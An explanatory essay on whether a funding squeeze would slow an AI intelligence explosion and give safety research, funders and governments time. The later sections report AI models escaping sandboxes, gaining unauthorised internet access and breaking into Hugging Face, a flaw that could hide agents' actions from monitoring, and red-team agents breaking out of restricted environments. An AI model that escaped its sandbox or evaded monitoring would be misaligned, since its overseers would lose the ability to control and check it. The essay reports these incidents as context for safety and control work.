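Returns to research are the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates when returns are above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows down when they are below 1.

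Ideas get harder to find in most fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. An explosion is still possible if AI can increase that effort fast enough.

Forethought, a research organization, published two papers on this possibility in 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares the two papers' estimates of returns with his own and with those of Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025). The last column of the table below applies each central estimate to a simple case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the AI researchers never duplicate one another's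 work, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Returns (range) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 10.3 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 4.1 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 3.1 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 2.9 years |
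| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 1.7 years |
| Eth and Davidson | Progress in several areas compared with growth in research | 1–4 | 1.2–5 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With returns of exactly 1, they take five years. An explosion with returns of 1.07 finishes them less than a year sooner, and the tenth doubling still takes four months. With returns of 1.89, the tenth doubling takes about ten days. People who discovered a problem during the tenth doubling might have time to respond in four months, but hardly in ten days.

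With returns of 1.26, the thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years, the same as in the first section's example, where developers spend 2.5 times as much every year. Software improvements alone would replace everything that growing budgets and better chips now contribute. If returns are 0.83, progress on fixed hardware soon slows, and buying more chips becomes important again. The published ranges include both outcomes.

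### When people still do part of the research

Standard models of research add up researchers' contributions, so enough weak researchers equal a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

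In his model, an explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with less compute for each.

The need for human researchers could limit the speed of research a lot or very little, depending on the share of research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. At that value, unlimited compute would speed up research at most sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them.

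To estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks, he assumes that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person. METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Counting only the part of this growth that came from software, he gets capability returns of 3.45, above the required 1.

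The returns for efficiency are much closer to the threshold of 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives the returns of 1.07 in the table. The result depends heavily on both growth rates. He considers growth in research labour from about 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and that range alone would move the returns from about 1.4 down to 0.8. Headcount is also only a rough measure of research effort.

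When Tadepalli varied all his inputs across the published ranges, 49% of simulations produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so the result depends mostly on one poorly measured rate.

The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is the limit that matters most for a funding squeeze. Accounting for it could make an explosion less likely than his simulations suggest. The model also treats superhuman research judgement as ordinary efficiency, although such judgement could make an explosion more likely.

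### How much research does AI do in 2026?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of AI's role in the company's research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely on its own. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any area.

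Anthropic, which sells the AI it is rating, drew these numbers from internal work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits that there is no standard method and that AI helped to judge the work of AI. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss as measurement error. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, nearly six for every employee.

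Automating a quarter of research tasks could speed up progress by much more or much less than a quarter. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 26% of research tasks at no cost and people did the rest, research would go at most 2.2 times as fast. Real agents still need supervision, which lowers the figure, but they also help with most of the other tasks, which raises it.

Human review is one of the remaining limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the people who check it became the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even an AI that writes code instantly would only double the project's speed.

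From August to October, METR examined Anthropic using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup and ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. This account is second-hand and covers only one company.

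If it is right, AI labour has already sped up progress without faster growth in spending on training. In the first section's example, methods improve threefold a year. At twice that pace, they would improve ninefold, and effective compute would grow 1.4 × 9 = 12.6-fold a year with spending frozen, compared with 10.5-fold with rising budgets and the old pace of research. AI help of this size could therefore fully offset a spending freeze. But Anthropic's compute kept growing during the period that METR studied, so nobody has yet seen whether the faster pace would continue under a freeze.

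AI cannot yet fully replace human workers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models, including the top two on its Capabilities Index, did real tasks from the organisation's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, tries to calculate how useful AI would have to become. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

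returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Cunningham and his colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last number at 6.5 from the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. The middle number then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

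To estimate the actual gain roughly, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the feedback falls short of the 15% needed, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

The engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. A wider METR survey of technical workers found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4% a point. But the 15% threshold assumes that methods improve threefold a year. At the sixfold rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, the threshold drops to about 9%, almost exactly the gain per point that the engineers' figure implies. At a tenfold rate, which the paper also lists, it drops to about 7%,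 and the feedback would already sustain itself if the engineers were right. Accounting for recent growth in AI labour would raise the threshold, because the more effort recent progress required, the lower the returns to research.

So the paper's conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the margin could easily disappear. In METR's note on the paper (2026), two of its authors warn that the calculation is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point also seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

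An acceleration might also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI learns to make one of them 1,000 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double it. The paper calls these short accelerations growth spurts and predicts them where people can quickly check whether a change has worked, as with making programs run faster. Progress in those areas might be fast while AI's judgement about which problems to study improves slowly.

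### Would investors leave compute fixed?

These calculations hold hardware constant, but investors would have strong reason to buy more of it if AI became good at research. Better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and more chips make better AI.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes this response. It calculates investment from what people expect to gain, so early success with AI attracts more money. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, much as a rush to build data centres raises the price of electricians and transformers. Tadepalli takes the elasticity between tasks from *GATE*, so tasks that AI can't do slow growth in both models.

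Davidson's forecast in the first section, from his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, counts both hardware and software. Money affects the forecast through the amount of compute, one of the two parts of what he calls effective compute. Even so, he thought a takeoff of less than three years was about as likely as not. So needing expensive chips doesn't by itself imply that a takeoff would last decades.

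*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that, under its assumptions, the strengths of the two kinds of feedback add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. At 9% a point, the software feedback contributes about 0.56. The paper puts AI companies' revenue growth at about threefold a year, and the Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so revenue grows about 8% per point. Multiplying this by the same 6.5 gives about 0.51 for the revenue feedback. The total is 1.07, just over the threshold, which neither kind of feedback would reach alone.

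This sum is very rough and probably too high. It attributes all revenue growth to better AI, though much of it came from customers who were slow to adopt earlier models, and it uses the engineers' optimistic estimate. But it shows how a shortage of money could matter even if compute isn't a strict bottleneck. If a squeeze stopped companies from spending revenue on chips, the total would fall by about half. OpenAI experienced much the same effect in the autumn of 2026, when its revenue was flat and stronger models brought it no more money to spend.

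The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of chips and energy are unlikely to stall AI progress, because no slowdown is visible so far. Anthropic published that view in June, before investors turned against AI shares. Since data centres take time to finish after they are financed, a slowdown might not be visible until 2028.

The same delay limits what money can do during takeoff. If software improved 1,000-fold in a year or two, the rise would be over before most newly ordered data centres opened. Scarce funding could then affect it only through the number of chips developers already had when it began. If the rise took five or ten years, developers would need several rounds of new data centres, and investors could make it much slower by refusing to pay for them.

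## Would slower progress produce better control methods?

If scarce money delays advanced AI, the delay makes people safer only if control methods improve in the meantime. Improving them takes calendar time, researchers, money, capable models to study, and institutions willing to act on the results. A funding squeeze adds calendar time but could reduce the other four.

### How much is an extra year worth?

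Some of the work on control methods takes years, however many people do it. Researchers often have to finish one experiment before they know which to run next. Lawmakers tend to wait for experts to agree, and how long that takes varies. Mathematicians can accept a new proof within months, but geologists took decades to accept that continents move. Concern about biased algorithms spread through AI policy in about five years, yet experts still disagree about what developers should do. Once control methods exist, every developer with enough chips has to learn and apply them, including those who never believed AI was dangerous.

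A delay can also be too short to matter. If control methods need twenty years and AI that could escape human control is four years away, neither a two-year delay nor a ten-year delay is long enough. But nobody knows how long the work will take, so even a short delay has some value. If the work is equally likely to take any length of time up to thirty years, the chance that the methods are ready within four years is 13%. A two-year delay, about what a spending freeze caused in the earlier example, raises the chance to 20%, and a ten-year delay raises it to 47%. The thirty-year range is a guess, and with a wider range each extra year of delay would raise the chance by less.

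### Will there be enough researchers?

An extra year helps more if more people are working on the problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which works out to growth of about 40% a year. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 did other work, such as governance and advocacy. One reader thought the count missed dozens of organisations.

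The table below starts with 1,100 people and shows the total years of full-time work they do while effective compute rises a thousandfold, as in the earlier example, with and without a spending freeze.

| Case | Length of the rise | Yearly change in safety staff | Years of work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2.9 years | +40% | 5,400 |
| Freeze, safety field unaffected | 4.8 years | +40% | 13,200 |
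| Freeze, safety field grows half as fast | 4.8 years | +20% | 8,400 |
| Freeze, safety field stops growing | 4.8 years | None | 5,300 |
| Freeze, safety field shrinks | 4.8 years | −20% | 3,200 |

The two-year delay more than doubles the total safety work done if limits on funding and talent don't affect the safety field, but it doesn't increase that total if they stop the field from growing.

The fourth case is somewhat better than it looks, because a small team working for longer duplicates less of its own work. At the rate of duplication in the earlier example, 1,100 people working for 4.8 years make about 28% more progress than the growing field makes in 2.9 years. Extra time therefore helps a little even when the field doesn't grow. It doesn't help enough to make up for the loss of staff in the last case, where the field ends up with about a third of its original staff.

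A funding squeeze might also bring people into safety work. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) encourages the organisations it funds to consider higher salaries to compete for top researchers. Few could match the stock awards at a leading developer, but they could come much closer if those awards lost most of their value. Coefficient Giving also thinks many people at the leading developers could do more good by starting their own projects. A fall in AI share prices would give those people less reason to stay, though it would also leave fewer of them rich enough to fund a project themselves.

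### How much money does safety work have?

Funding for safety work has grown even faster than the number of people doing it. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

*AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main charitable funders expect to give in 2026. The total is about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $500 million in 2025. Many of the 2026 figures are guesses. The estimate for Longview Philanthropy, for example, doubles the amount by which a total on its website rose in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder gave it to another.

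Capability work has far more money. S&P Global (2026) reports that AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, about 400 times as much as these funders gave to safety. The comparison is loose, because most AI investment pays for hardware and the safety total leaves out spending by developers and governments. Comparing staff pay is fairer, since safety organisations spend much of their money on people. The $1.8 billion would cover a little over a quarter of Anthropic's personnel costs at the rate of early 2026.

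However, more money would not immediately buy much more safety work. Coefficient Giving says its staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Part of the reason, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, is that when nobody has applied to fill an important gap, a funder has to work out what is missing and find someone to lead the work, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications.

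So a modest cut in donations would probably reduce the field's work by a smaller percentage than its funding. Starting and stopping funding would do more damage. Organisations need time to hire and plan, which is why Coefficient Giving considers money now worth more than the same amount in two years. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Grants this long could sustain an organisation through a short downturn if the donor can still pay.

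### Would safety money disappear in the same bust?

AI safety suddenly lost one of its largest new funders, the charitable foundation of FTX's founder, when the cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. *Longtermist Funders* describes the collapse as the loss of a significant planned source of money, which other funders have partly replaced. The number of people working on AI safety still nearly tripled over the next three years.

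AI safety's recovery from the collapse of FTX is encouraging but may not be repeated. FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI, in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI boom that followed brought attention and recruits to the field when it needed them. In an AI bust, donors would lose money while the public lost interest.

Donors are also becoming more dependent on AI shares. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the expected total for 2026, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a cofounder of Facebook. How badly a crash would hurt them depends on how much of that fortune is still in technology shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that it will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026.

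Anthropic is the largest new source of charitable money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes an estimate that combines shares the company has put into a public benefit fund, shares its employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions. The total was worth about $156 billion on the day of the listing and $144 billion two trading days later. The $12 billion fall is more than six times what the funders above expect to give to AI safety in 2026, although much of Anthropic's money will presumably go to other causes.

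Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to keep their shares for up to a year after the listing. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* adds that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. A crash before then would shrink the donations.

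Even a much smaller windfall might be more than the field could use at first. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models the money that could come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In its projections, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion. The field's capacity to spend doesn't catch up until 2033. If both fortunes fell by 80%, the remaining $1.4 billion would still be more than the field could spend in 2028.

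This result is less reassuring than it seems because the model probably underestimates how much the field can spend. It puts safety funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion, well below what Coefficient Giving alone says it committed. The model also assumes that donors keep giving the planned share of their wealth, but someone who has just lost 80% of a fortune may well decide to wait.

Donors could keep the safety field growing through a freeze fairly cheaply. In the table above, a field that keeps growing does 7,900 more years of work than one that stops. At $500,000 per year of work, including some compute, that comes to about $4 billion over nearly five years, or roughly $800 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than that in 2026. Whether a squeeze helps safety may depend largely on whether a few rich donors set money aside before it starts.

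### Can researchers prepare without the most capable models?

Some safety work can't be done until the AI it concerns exists. In Yudkowsky's example, researchers learn little about an AI that can fully hide its actions by testing a predecessor that can't. If a shortage of funding or talent delays more capable models, it also delays this research, and researchers spend the extra years studying weaker ones. Progress could then be faster when funding returns, leaving less time to study the more capable models.

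Capable models can also do some of the safety work. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of the flaws let agents move between systems and reach the live internet.

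OpenAI made its repairs and restarted training 11 days after the pause began. Human testers would probably have needed longer to find as much. But AI agents are unusually well suited to security work because a successful escape is easy to recognise. They may help much less with alignment questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

Agents and experiments both need compute, which a bust could make cheaper. Coefficient Giving already encourages organisations to consider larger compute budgets for technical research. If bankrupt builders' data centres were rented out again at half the price, as in the earlier example, the same grant would buy twice as many experiments. Outside researchers would still depend on developers for access to the best models, and a developer short of chips might prefer to use the ones it had for paying customers.

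Researchers also have plenty left to study in present models, and would hardly run out during a delay of a year or two. Over a longer delay, their findings might go out of date. Today's leading models learn largely from human writing, which seems to give them a good grasp of what people want. If developers eventually turned to a different design, some of those findings would no longer apply.

### Would governments use the time?

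Government testing bodies would benefit from a few more years. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the American, British and European bodies that test advanced AI as small teams that need to grow quickly. They have to hire contractors or rely on outside experts just to carry out their basic duties. They also need results they can compare across models and developers, and each round of tests should build on the last. Most of this takes time and skilled staff, but costs very little by the standards of the AI industry. Governments fund these bodies, so a fall in AI shares would threaten them less directly than it would threaten charities.

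Willingness to act is harder to sustain. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They signed it when progress was very fast, in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. A bust would remove much of that urgency. Politicians who watched AI companies lose money might reasonably conclude that the technology had been oversold and turn to other problems.

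A slowdown might help with laws already under way, since officials could write detailed rules without the technology changing every few months. But it would do little to persuade a government that had not yet decided to act.

### Do developers cut safety work when money is short?

A developer that needs cash has a reason to release a model early. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, an 11-day delay would cost about $300 million in revenue, and a six-month delay would cost $5 billion. OpenAI, which expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, could easily afford the 11-day delay. The six-month delay would be much harder to accept for a company that was already struggling to raise money.

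Documented cases are few and disputed. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The company reportedly divided the team's work among existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The report suggests that preparing to sell shares can change how a company organises safety work, but it doesn't show that OpenAI spent less on that work.

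OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the beginning of October. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and all three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Neither side blamed the company's finances, so if the employees are right, a developer can weaken its safety work even when it isn't short of money.

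On the other hand, OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days in September, even though it was also trying to raise tens of billions of dollars. That counts in its favour, though such a short pause is a small sacrifice. None of these cases involves a leading developer that was running out of cash, so we can't tell from them what one would do.

### What OpenAI did with its pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped some of its most advanced training in the summer and moved resources towards safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of danger on the company's scale for cyberattacks. The post lists work on securing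 research environments, monitoring the written reasoning that models produce as they work, and alignment.

The Straits Times reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs.

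The September pause is decent evidence that a few days can be useful when a developer knows what it wants to fix. It is weaker evidence about a funding squeeze, because during the pauses OpenAI still had its staff, chips and most advanced models, and could assign all of them to safety. In a squeeze, a developer would have fewer chips than it had planned for and good commercial reasons to use them for customers. Eleven days is also far too short for new research that might take twenty years.

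### A planned decade

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors recommend a much longer deliberate delay. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as about a decade of slower, more transparent development that leaves time to solve alignment.

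The plan would change how quickly AI improves as well as when it arrives. Axios' *First look* quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. The plan calls for a verified agreement between the major powers, under which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly. Developers would share everything about their AI except the model weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

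Readers of the scenario's announcement disagreed about whether this would be enough. One argued that limits on large data centres won't help if researchers publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research. Kokotajlo saw some benefit in such restrictions but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader doubted that a decade would be long enough, because people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. This reader wanted a longer delay, to be used for raising human intelligence. Kokotajlo thought that raising most people's intelligence within thirty years was almost impossible.

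These disputes are about how long control methods take to develop and what people would do in the meantime, and a funding squeeze raises the same uncertainties. But the plan deliberately holds back research on AI methods while the supply of compute grows, whereas a squeeze mainly cuts compute. One participant preferred a variant closer to a squeeze, in which governments restrict the supply of chips and research on AI methods continues more slowly. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but only because governments would keep the restrictions in place after investors wanted to spend again.

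The advantage of a delay caused by markets over either version of the plan is that it needs no treaty. If investors everywhere stop paying for data centres, no government has to inspect a rival's chips, and a cautious developer doesn't lose its lead by slowing down alone. Countries whose governments pay for AI regardless of profit would be least affected.

But investors won't ask whether control methods are ready before they start spending again. OpenAI restarted training after it had tested its defences and repaired the flaws it found. A government agreement could likewise require AI to pass a set of tests before each step to greater capability, though one commenter said that *AI 2040* expects its treaty to fall apart eventually. A funding squeeze, however, could end after six months because interest rates fell or one company reported good sales, and the safety field could be smaller by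 then than when the squeeze began.
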